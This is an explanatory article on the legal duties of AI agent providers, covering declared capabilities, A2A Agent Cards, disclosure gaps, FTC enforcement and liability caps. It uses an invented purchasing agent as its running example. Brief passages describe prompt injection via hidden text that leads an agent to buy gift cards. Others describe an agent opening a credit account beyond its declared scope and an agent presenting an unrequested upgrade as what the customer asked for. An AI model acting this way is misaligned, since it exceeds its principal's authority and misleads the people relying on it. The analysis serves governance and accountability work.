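# What the provider of an AI agent owes: declared capabilities, reliability and monitoring

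## Who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out through other software, with little human input. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, whereas a chatbot can only recommend a flight for the user to book. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars, and consumers use them for shopping and general help. The agent provider is the company that builds the agent and offers it to others. Its duties come from its contracts, from the general law on careless conduct and defective products, and increasingly from statutes about AI. The provider owes some of these duties to the person for whom the agent acts, and may owe others to the people the agent deals with.

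A company's fair obligations depend a good deal on what it controls, and an agent provider rarely controls the whole agent. Other companies usually supply the model and many of the tools, and the customer decides what to ask the agent to do and which accounts it can access.

### What an agent is made of

The reasoning part of an agent is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to write prose, plans and commands. On its own, the model only produces text. Singapore's state agency for the digital sector, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the other components that turn a model into an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, these are instructions that define the agent's role and limits, a memory of earlier interactions, the ability to plan a series of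 steps, and tools.

A tool is software that the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a program that operates a browser. Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool and whose accounts it may use. An agent that may only read a customer database can do far less damage than one that may also delete it. However, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article for businesses, points out that an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details to do anything useful.

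The parts work in a loop. A coordinating program, which *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls a wrapper, passes the user's request to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to enter. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step or reports that it has finished. In an agent that operates a web browser, the model interprets a screenshot and chooses where to click, and the browser tool performs the click. Most tools follow fixed rules and do the same thing each time, but the model can respond to the same request with different steps on different days.

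Several parties also write an agent's instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, separates four layers. The company that trains the model fixes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its general behaviour. The company that hosts the model adds a system instruction, the company that builds a product on it adds a developer prompt, and the user types a request. Developer prompts override user prompts for safety and security. A user's request therefore adds to instructions that other people wrote first and that the user usually cannot read.

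### Who controls which part

IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) sorts the companies and people around an agent by what each can change. It reports the discussions of a working group of more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The division used here is the group's, except that IMDA calls the agent provider a "system provider" and the tool supplier a "tooling provider".

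| Actor | What it controls | What it does not control | Mistakes it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in guardrails, permitted uses | How others adapt the model, prompt it and use it | Biased or wrong training data, weak content filters |
| Tool supplier | The tool's code, its security, who may call it and how often | When the agent calls the tool, and for what purpose | Faulty code, access wider than the task needs |
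| Agent provider | Choice of tools, standing instructions, order of steps, approval and logging features | How customers use the agent and rely on it, the quality of their data | Flaws in the design of the whole system |
| Deployer (a business that puts the agent to work) | Permissions, extra safeguards, staff oversight, choice of use | Design flaws, tool outages | Wrong use case, no periodic checks |
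| End user | The request and its limits, approval of steps where the agent asks | Design flaws, tool outages | Skipping a required check, using the agent outside approved uses |

IMDA describes these roles as archetypes without strict boundaries. Its longer list adds platform providers, whose services others use to build agents, and firms that supply or run the software that routes work from step to step. One company can have several roles. A model developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also the agent provider, and a business that builds agents for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

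The model developer can change how the model behaves for everyone but does not know whether a given customer uses it to order paper or to handle medical records. The deployer knows the task but cannot alter the model. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), an English law firm's commentary, likewise observes that nobody in an AI supply chain sees all of it. The agent provider stands between the developer and the deployer. IMDA notes that a model developer will not have tested how its model interacts with the memory, tools and outside systems that a particular agent combines. The provider is therefore the first company able to test the assembled product.

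Responsibility for an AI agent can also be divided by decision. *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes five layers of human choice behind any AI system: its objective, its training, its deployment with certain permissions and safeguards, the user's instructions, and continuing care after release. No court has to follow this proposal, but it shows something a list of companies can hide, that a provider keeps making choices after the sale.

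### For whom the agent acts

The principal is the person or business on whose behalf the agent acts. The counterparty is the person or business the agent deals with for its principal, such as a shop. A third party neither uses the agent nor deals with it but suffers its effects, such as someone whose personal data an agent exposes while working for a stranger. Legal writing often uses "third party" for the counterparty too. The distinction is useful because a counterparty, unlike a bystander, has had some chance to set terms for the dealing.

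These roles depend on the transaction, so the same person can hold different ones. If a shopper tells her own assistant to find and buy a flight, she is the principal and the airline is the counterparty. If she instead asks the service agent on the airline's website for the same flight, the airline is the principal and she is the counterparty, however helpful the agent may be to her. *Agents Aren't Agents* uses nearly this second case, a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' agent for a seat from San Francisco to Seattle under $300, and classes the traveller as an outsider to the relationship between the airline and its agent.

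The provider's position depends on which party it supplies. A company that supplies the shopper's assistant has a contract with the shopper and usually none with the airline. A company that supplies the airline's service agent has a contract with the airline, and the shopper may never learn its name. If the shopper's assistant books through the airline's agent, each provider has a contract with its own customer and usually none with the other side.

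### Why the software cannot answer for the result

Legal duties fall on people and organisations, and software is neither. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* concludes that a shopping assistant, for example, can neither incur liability nor enter agreements itself, and that its purchases are contracts of its user. A judgment against the software would achieve little, because it has no assets from which to pay a victim. *Agents Aren’t Agents* adds that software is not disciplined, as human agents are, by the fear of liability or a lost reputation. The paper also argues that AI agents would be unfit to be legal agents even if they were granted legal personhood, because trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on them, so they cannot give any one principal their undivided loyalty.

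A claimant has to name the company that supplies or runs the wrapper, though technical writers sometimes treat the agent itself as responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, for example, gives "the AI agent" ultimate responsibility for protecting the user from harm and resolving problems with third parties. The phrase works there as shorthand for the wrapper.

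Courts and tribunals have already held companies liable for what their AI systems tell people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), recounted in Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement fare within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of Google's own business. Both cases concern false statements, so they support liability for an agent's purchases or deletions only by analogy.

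California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still prove their case. US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright reports that it could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Srinivasan (2026) doubts that rules built around developer, deployer and user are enough, because she thinks they leave gaps when an agent does something at run time that nobody considered in the original design.

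The absence of legal personality also limits the claims that people can bring. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, even if the employer is not at fault. According to Enyo Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, an expert legal statement of July 2026, concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself. An English claimant must therefore base the claim on something that a person or company did, failed to do or promised.

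### The legal ideas in brief

The companies in the chain and their customers mostly settle who bears which risk by contract. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will sue providers whose agents fail to deliver the promised capabilities. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a limit lawyers call privity, so a bystander generally can't sue a provider for breaking a promise to its customer.

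To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what the law expects of a reasonable actor in the same position), and thereby caused them a loss of a foreseeable type. No contract is necessary, so negligence is the usual claim for third parties.

Strict product liability makes a producer liable for damage from a defective product without proof of fault. Its coverage of AI varies by jurisdiction. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that English law applies it mainly to AI inside physical products, and IMDA finds that Singapore's rules do not cover losses from AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is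 whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

The law of agency applies when one person, the legal agent, acts for another, the principal, in dealings with outsiders. The principal must honour the deals it authorised and, under the doctrine of apparent authority, deals that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised. The legal agent owes the principal loyalty and care.

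This last body of law fits AI agents badly because a legal agent must consent to the role. It may fit the people around the software better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that a government department configures, equips with credentials and presents to citizens as acting for it. The paper expects a court to treat the agent as the department's instrument and to hold the department responsible for what the agent does. Stern and Greenwood consider a company that operates a shopping assistant for a customer. The customer could argue that the company is her legal agent and owes her duties of loyalty, and a court would look at the terms she accepted and how she configured the assistant. Stern and Greenwood say only that such a relationship "may" exist, and some providers draft their terms with this question in mind.

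### A purchasing agent

In an invented example, a software company sells a purchasing agent to small businesses. The company declares on its product page that the agent orders office supplies from approved sellers, up to $500 an order. It pays a developer for access to the model the agent runs on, and another firm supplies the tool that fills in order forms on sellers' websites.

An architecture practice with thirty employees subscribes to an AI purchasing agent. The office manager enters the list of approved sellers, connects the agent to the practice's accounts with those sellers and to a company payment card, and types her requests in ordinary language. The agent places orders without asking her first, and she reviews them once a week. IMDA also uses this arrangement as an illustration.

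The software company is the agent provider. The practice is the deployer and the principal, the office manager is the end user, and each seller is a counterparty. The sellers receive orders in the practice's name through their ordinary web shops and have no contract with the software company.

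## What a declared capability is

A declared capability is a provider's statement of what its agent can do, under which conditions and within which limits. The purchasing agent's product page, for example, states that the agent can order office supplies (the task) from approved sellers (the condition) for up to $500 an order (the limit). The statement doesn't include how often the agent orders the wrong item. It also doesn't restrain the software, which could place a $5,000 order if nothing else stopped it.

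### Ability, declaration, permission and authority

People often confuse four things when they discuss AI agents. An agent's ability is what it can actually do with its model and tools. The declaration is what the provider says about that ability. Permissions are what the agent's accounts, credentials and tool settings technically let it do. Authority is what the principal has allowed it to do.

The provider writes the declaration before the sale, the deployer sets most permissions when it connects its accounts, and the principal grants authority whenever she wants something done, often in a sentence of plain English. Ability results indirectly from the model's training and the provider's choice of tools, and people learn about it by testing the agent or watching it work. Any two of the four can therefore differ, as these cases for the purchasing agent show.

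| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Ability and declaration | A seller redesigns its order form and the agent can no longer fill it in, but the product page still promises orders from approved sellers. |
| Ability and permission | The agent can write and send a cancellation email, but the practice has given it read-only access to the mailbox. |
| Ability and authority | The agent can order furniture, but the office manager has asked it only for paper and toner. |
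| Declaration and permission | The product page gives a limit of $500, but the company payment card accepts charges up to $5,000. |
| Declaration and authority | The office manager tells the agent to buy a $900 drawing table, which is more than the provider declares it can handle. |
| Permission and authority | The practice's accounts with sellers also let the agent buy gift cards, which nobody at the practice has allowed. |

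Some well-known products can also do more than their providers declare. Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, classes it as general-purpose because it can do general tasks by writing code. A customer who subscribes to fix bugs could also use it to sort her tax receipts.

It is especially hard to make an agent's permission match its authority, because permission sits in settings that software can check and authority depends on what a person meant. Bu (2026) points out in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* that a record of an agent calling a tool does not prove that the principal had delegated that use of the tool. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets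 internet standards. Prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, can make an agent use its permissions without authority. If hidden text on a seller's page leads the agent to buy ten gift cards, the account and the payment card are both valid and every technical check passes, though nobody at the practice asked for the cards.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

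The EU's AI Act (2024) has a related concept, "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends for an AI system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation all count as evidence of that purpose. Because a product page counts as well as the manual, the software company would find it hard to argue that a narrower manual cancelled its $500 sentence.

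A declared capability describes what an agent can do, while its intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for it. A provider can intend an agent to screen job applications and build one that screens them badly. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act separately requires instructions that describe the system's capabilities and the limits of its performance.

The concept is harder to apply to agents that have no specific job. Microsoft, for example, describes its Foundry Agent Service, a platform on which other companies build agents, as "flexible and use-case agnostic". A company that uses the platform to build a purchasing agent gives that agent a much narrower purpose, and becomes the agent provider whose statements count as the declaration.

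The Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition fits well when an office manager asks the purchasing agent for laboratory chemicals. It fits less well when she asks for toner and the agent itself chooses a method that nobody declared.

### Unfit tasks and undeclared abilities

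An agent can act outside its declared capabilities by attempting a task it is unfit for. Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent to choose fire doors for a client's building, and it orders doors with the wrong rating. An agent can also act outside them by using an ability its provider never declared. Suppose a seller's order form fails, and the agent opens a trade credit account with the seller in the practice's name and uses it to order the toner. The right toner arrives on time, but the practice now owes money on terms that nobody there has read.

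In the fire door example, the office manager mainly needed to know the agent's limits. The provider knows more than the customer about how well the agent performs, and an honest statement of those limits would have let her choose the doors herself or ask an engineer. The provider should therefore test the agent on tasks just outside its declared job, tell customers where its competence ends, and design it to decline or ask when a request goes further. Tools for this already exist. Microsoft offers developers an evaluation called "intent resolution", which covers, among other things, whether an agent reminds users of the scope of its capabilities. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format in which agents send each other work, has separate statuses for tasks that an agent rejects and tasks that need more input.

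Better information about office supplies would not have prevented the agent from opening the credit account. The office manager made an ordinary request inside the declared limits and had no reason to expect anything else. The provider chose the agent's tools, so it is better placed to find out what the agent can do with them beyond its job, withhold the tools the job does not need, and warn customers about any extra capabilities that remain. The provider also needs different tests, because a test that counts correct deliveries would record the toner order as a success.

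General-purpose tools make undeclared abilities common. Microsoft's platform lets developers equip an agent with a tool that writes and runs Python code, a tool that operates a web browser, and more than 1,400 ready-made connections to other software. No provider could list everything that an agent with such tools might do. A provider could instead declare broadly that the agent "handles office tasks". That declaration would arguably cover the credit account, but it might also cover the fire doors. The provider would then have promised competence at both, with whatever liability follows if the promise is false.

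Some incidents involve both an undeclared capability and a reliability failure. If the agent had opened the credit account and then ordered the toner twice, the provider would have to explain why the agent could open accounts at all and why it duplicated the order.

### Marketing, documentation and system cards

Most buyers first learn about an agent's declared capabilities from marketing. Staufer and colleagues found that advertised uses cluster around research and summarising information (12 of 30 agents), business workflows such as sales and support (11), and operating browsers or other programs (7). Buyers can get a fair idea from these categories of the work the provider has in mind, but little sense of where the agent stops doing it well.

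Documentation can be much more specific. Microsoft's "transparency note" for the Foundry Agent Service gives examples of intended uses, most of which include human review. In one, a hospital assistant's agent compiles orientation material for new nurses, and the personnel department approves it. In another, a factory supervisor's agent suggests when to restock, and managers make the decision. Human approval is part of the use Microsoft presents as suitable, so a customer who removes it is outside the declared use even if the task stays the same.

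The note also advises against uses such as diagnosing patients or prescribing drugs, and against those that could affect a person's legal rights or access to credit or housing. It lists as limitations that answers may become fragmented or misleading when a developer gives one agent many tools, and that a shopping agent may serve speakers of under-represented languages less well. These warnings are useful, but they include no numbers, so a developer cannot tell whether ten tools are too many or fifty.

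System cards are reports in which AI companies describe how they tested a system, chiefly for dangerous behaviour. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user, covers compliance with usage policies, attempts to defeat its safeguards, invented facts, fairness, help with weapons, hacking ability and autonomy. Of these, the tests for invented facts come closest to showing whether the agent will do the job properly, which is the ordinary customer's concern. A good system card is stronger evidence than a product page because it reports tests, but those tests may not cover the abilities the provider sells.

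A provider can also declare that testing took place without disclosing what the testing found. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, its platform for building business agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Customers therefore can't tell what weaknesses, if any, the firm found.

### The Agent Card, field by field

Machine-readable declarations let other software find out what an agent offers. The best known is the Agent Card of the A2A protocol, which Google created and the Linux Foundation now governs. The provider publishes the card as a small structured file at a standard address on its website. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* explains that other agents read the card to judge whether the agent suits a task and how to contact it. An agent with an exaggerated card can therefore be given work before any person has read the card.

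The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the card's fields. The table gives the main ones, with what another program can verify about each.

| Field | What the provider enters | What a client can verify |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Free text about the agent | Nothing beyond the text itself |
| `provider` (optional) | The organisation's name and web address | Whether the card sits on that organisation's site |
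| `version` | The provider's own version number | That the number has changed, but not what changed in the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Addresses and protocol versions | Whether the connection works |
| `capabilities` | Protocol features, such as live updates during a task | Whether each feature works when called |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` (optional) | How a client must identify itself | Whether the agent refuses clients that do not |
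| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The types of file and data it handles | Whether it accepts and returns them |
| `skills` | A name, description and keywords for each skill, with optional examples | That the provider lists the skill, but not how well the agent performs it |
| `signatures` (optional) | A cryptographic signature over the card | That the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text |

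The `capabilities` field covers technical features of communication and has little to do with capability in the ordinary sense. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls the field "a promise, not a wish list". The protocol attaches some requirements to what a card declares. For instance, if a card does not offer notifications, the agent must answer a request for them with a specified error.

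Capabilities in the ordinary sense are listed under `skills`, which the specification calls "largely a descriptive concept" and defines as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at". Neither the card nor the entry for a skill has a standard field for a success rate, a test result, a spending limit or a use to avoid. The purchasing agent's $500 limit would appear as text in a description. The provider could link to fuller documentation or add an extension, but a client would have to know how to interpret it. The protocol also allows a fuller card for clients that have identified themselves, so a provider may show them more than it shows other clients.

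A signature makes the card more trustworthy in a limited way. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, explains that someone who intercepts or replaces an unsigned card could send clients to another address or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. The signature ties the contents to a key the client already trusts, and it still works when the card is copied into a registry. The client needs an independent reason to trust the key, because if it fetches the key from a location given in the signature, a forger can supply both the signature and the key.

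A provider can validly sign a card that exaggerates what its agent can do. Bu's general rule is that a signed assertion becomes a proven property only if the verifier checks evidence that establishes the property. The card contains no such evidence for a skill. A saved copy of a signed card is still useful in a dispute, because the provider will struggle to deny having made the declaration.

Each skill on the card may also carry its own security requirements, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a provider can use them to state which access rights the skill needs. The purchasing agent's ordering skill might need the right to place orders but not to open accounts. A deployer who compared the stated rights with those it had granted would notice any surplus, so this may be the most practical way the card helps keep an agent within its limits.

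Few companies seem to publish cards yet. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces. Of the 20,185 that answered, 65 providers had a card. Lane judged that 10 of the 65 met every structural requirement, 14 came close and 41 failed. The failure count is probably too high, because Lane marked cards down for using the field name `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 of the specification requires. Other faults are real, such as the 12 cards that do not give their skills as a list. The search would have missed agents that companies run privately. Some providers also publish a card without using the protocol it was designed for, apparently to have a standard place to describe an agent.

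### Capability manifests

Some proposals use "capability" to mean permission. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a capability manifest, a signed and versioned file that lists the permissions granted to an agent and the constraints on them. A principal could let an agent read email but not send it, or let it make payments up to a daily total. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires on 12 December 2026.

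The manifest would record who authorised an agent and what it is permitted to do, which an Agent Card omits. Under Singla's design, every chain of delegation must start from an identifiable person or organisation, and an agent that hands work to another agent cannot pass on permissions it does not hold. A seller that received an order could check that a named person or organisation had authorised the agent to make purchases of that size, but not whether the agent could tell printer paper from tracing paper.

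Evidence of ability would have to come from elsewhere. Singla's draft includes endorsements, which are signed statements by others that an agent served them well, and these feed into a reputation score. They resemble customer reviews more than tests, and a good record with small orders is weak evidence that an agent can handle large ones. The draft also leaves prompt injection out of its scope, so a manifest could be valid even while the agent followed a stranger's instructions.

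For the architecture practice, the card would contain the software company's claim that the agent can order supplies, and the manifest would record how much the practice allows the agent to spend. Someone would still have to test whether the agent orders the right things.

### What providers disclose in practice

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, is the most complete survey of what providers disclose. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that work with little supervision, handle general tasks, are open to the public, and have either substantial public interest or a major company behind them. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are agents that operate a browser or device, and thirteen are platforms for automating business tasks.

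*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes each agent in 45 fields, from price and legal entity to emergency stops and outside testing. Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The paper also appears in the proceedings of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

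No public information could be found for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields about safety and evaluation, eight for each agent, 135 were empty, or 56 percent, compared with about 8 percent of the other fields. Providers readily explain what an agent does and what it costs, but much less often publish evidence of how they checked its behaviour. They published results on tests of ability for nine of the 30 agents, but disclosed no results from internal safety testing for 25, and testing by outsiders could be documented for only three.

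The 56 percent needs a small correction because one of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that nobody has reported any. Eight agents had a known incident or security concern. If the other 22 were all counted as gaps, excluding this field would lower the share of empty safety fields to about 54 percent, so the finding still holds.

The gaps are largest among business platforms, which lack information for 66 percent of safety fields, against 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat applications. Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of information for Claude Code but only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent. Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The four are ChatGPT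 Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The true number may be lower than four. Another passage in the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card, and the entry for Claude Code refers to the card for Opus 4.5, a model the agent can run on. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the purchasing agent could open a credit account.

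The Index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and there appears to be no later count of the same kind. An empty field shows only that the authors found nothing public. The provider may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private or shared them with customers under contract. The Index also leaves out specialised agents, so it would not have included the purchasing agent. The authors caution that smaller providers may disclose more or less than the prominent ones they studied.

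## Disclosing limits, and what a disclaimer can do

A provider that publishes little about its agent still owes its customers the facts they need to decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results. No single law sets out this duty to disclose for AI agents. It follows from contract law, from the negligence rule that a supplier should warn of dangers it knows about, from consumer protection law and, for systems the EU classes as high-risk, from the AI Act.

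Disclosing an agent's limits informs the customer, while a disclaimer is a contract term that excludes or limits the provider's responsibility for a loss, and so affects who pays for it. Providers often try to disclose and disclaim in one sentence, such as "the agent may make mistakes".

### What to disclose, and in how much detail

Besides declaring the agent's capabilities, the provider should tell the principal about known failures and residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards have worked. A statement on any of these points can be true but useless. The table compares two ways the software company could describe its purchasing agent to the architecture practice, with invented figures.

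| Subject | Vague statement | Useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Handles your office purchasing | Orders stationery and printer supplies from sellers on your list, up to $500 an order |
| Accuracy | Highly accurate | Chose the wrong item in 14 of 1,000 test orders, mostly where a seller lists near-identical cartridges |
| Known failure | May make mistakes | Sometimes repeats an order when a seller's page times out |
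| Access | Connects securely to your accounts | Can also buy gift cards if the seller's account allows it |
| Residual risk | Use at your own risk | Hidden text on a seller's page can still mislead the agent, because our filter does not catch every attempt |

Each useful statement gives the office manager something to do. She can approve cartridge orders herself, look for duplicates, and ask the sellers to block gift cards on the practice's accounts. IMDA's working group thought disclosures should describe an agent's capabilities and limits in language end users can understand, so putting the figures in a technical appendix would not meet this standard.

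Article 13 of the EU AI Act is a good benchmark for detail, although it covers only high-risk systems and a stationery agent is very unlikely to be one. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to state the accuracy they tested and customers can expect, the measure they used, and any known circumstances that could change the result. They will also have to describe the human oversight arrangements and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

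Business contracts can go into similar detail. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a schedule called "Agent Scope", which lists the actions the agent may perform, the systems it may access, the conditions that trigger it and the points at which a person must approve. The law firm's advice is meant to protect providers. If a provider leaves the scope vague, a court may measure its duty of care against everything the agent could foreseeably do.

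Although no list of failures can be complete, customers can reasonably expect the provider to disclose what it knows and what sensible testing would have revealed. If ignorance were a complete excuse, a provider would be better off not testing. A provider worried that describing a weakness may help attackers can withhold the wording that works while still warning customers that hidden text on a web page may mislead the agent.

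The provider should also disclose any financial interest it has in the agent's choices. If the software company earns a commission from one seller, the office manager needs to know this before she lets the agent compare prices. Coyle argues in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that claims of neutral or optimal choice may mislead consumers when commercial incentives or the system's design influence the outcome, even if nobody was dishonest.

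### When to update the statement

A disclosure goes out of date when the agent changes or when the provider learns more about it. Providers that rent their model from another company have less control over when this happens. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* reports that these providers argue they cannot say when a model developer will retune, restrict or retire a model, and that they often learn of a change when everybody else does. This is a fair reason not to promise a stable model, but not a reason to keep quiet after a change, since the provider can rerun its tests on the new version and tell customers if the results differ.

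The provider should update its statement when a new model or tool changes how well the agent performs, when the agent gains an ability that customers would not expect, and when the provider discovers a failure that customers could guard against. Some of these updates can wait for the next edition of the manual, but if a fault duplicates payments, the provider should message its customers as soon as it has confirmed the fault.

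Quietly editing a web page is not enough to disclose a limit. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) discusses *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), in which the telephone company Talk America added an arbitration clause and other new terms to its customer agreement and posted them on its website without telling the customer. A US appeals court held that the new terms did not bind him. The case concerned contract terms, not safety warnings, but a provider would struggle to argue that an unannounced edit had informed anyone.

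A late warning can also leave the customer worse off than an early one. If the software company reveals in the sixth month that its agent is bad at ordering cartridges, the practice can avoid the fault from then on, but it may have paid for a year of an agent it would not have bought if it had known. Mondaq recommends that a contract that leaves a risk with the customer should say so openly and include agreed safeguards and a right to leave.

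### How overstatement creates liability

Suppose the software company advertises that its agent "never orders from a seller you have not approved", but the agent orders from an unapproved seller. The practice may have a claim for misrepresentation, which in English law is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, negligent if it had no reasonable grounds for believing it, and innocent if it had them. The practice can sometimes undo the contract even when the misrepresentation was innocent.

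Coyle expects most disputes over a buying agent's bad choices to involve negligent or innocent misrepresentation. She thinks fraud is possible if an agent upgrades a subscription and presents the upgrade as what the customer asked for, and the provider knew its system predictably favoured more profitable results. She thinks such cases will be rare and will depend heavily on the evidence.

American buyers may also rely on an express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a seller's factual promise about goods is a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". General praise, such as "the smartest way to shop", does not count. The Code gives no effect to a disclaimer that cannot reasonably stand alongside the promise, so a seller that promises its agent will buy only from approved shops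 cannot cancel that promise with a general "as is" clause.

This protection is limited because the Code covers goods, and courts disagree about whether that includes software that customers use online. Many contracts also state that they contain the entire agreement, which can exclude promises made on a product page. A careful buyer would therefore ask the provider to write those promises into the contract, and an Agent Scope schedule is a convenient place for them.

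Consumer protection authorities can act against a provider without having a contract with it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and Dickinson Wright notes that they and the FTC can act against companies that overstate how safe or accurate their AI is.

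### Enforcement over AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired or retained any lawyers. Under the order, which became final in February 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also forbids DoNotPay to claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

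Workado sold a tool it claimed could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively, and that in an independent test it was only 53 percent accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado did not have to pay a penalty. The order, final since August 2025, bars it from making claims about the product's effectiveness without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

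Both companies settled, so the FTC's allegations are not court findings, and neither product was an agent in the sense used here. Still, the cases apply readily to agents. DoNotPay claimed a competence it had not tested, and Workado advertised a figure without stating the condition under which it was true. A provider that tests a purchasing agent on three large sellers' websites and advertises its success rate for "any online shop" would make the same mistake as Workado.

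Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants OpenAI barred from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. At least as the law firm describes it, this request goes further than the FTC's orders, which let the companies make their claims again once they have the evidence. Florida's would rule out these descriptions altogether. The lawsuit doesn't yet show what a court would accept.

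### Who answers for the agent under providers' terms

Providers sound much less confident in their contracts than in their advertising. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically offer software "as is", without any promise that it is accurate, reliable or fit for its purpose. Many also tell customers not to rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions. The law firm adds that most contracts exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and limit the supplier's total liability to the fees the customer paid.

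The cap can be very low. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. If the practice pays the software company $40 a month under a contract that caps liability at a year's fees, the practice can recover at most $480 when the agent places a mistaken $5,000 order.

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four made users bear the risk of relying on the service, through accuracy warnings, limits on liability and similar clauses, and none accepted defined duties of loyalty or care. Paying for a better subscription generally bought more access or capacity but did not change the legal position. Greenwood is not neutral, since he wants providers to accept such duties, but his description matches Clifford Chance's.

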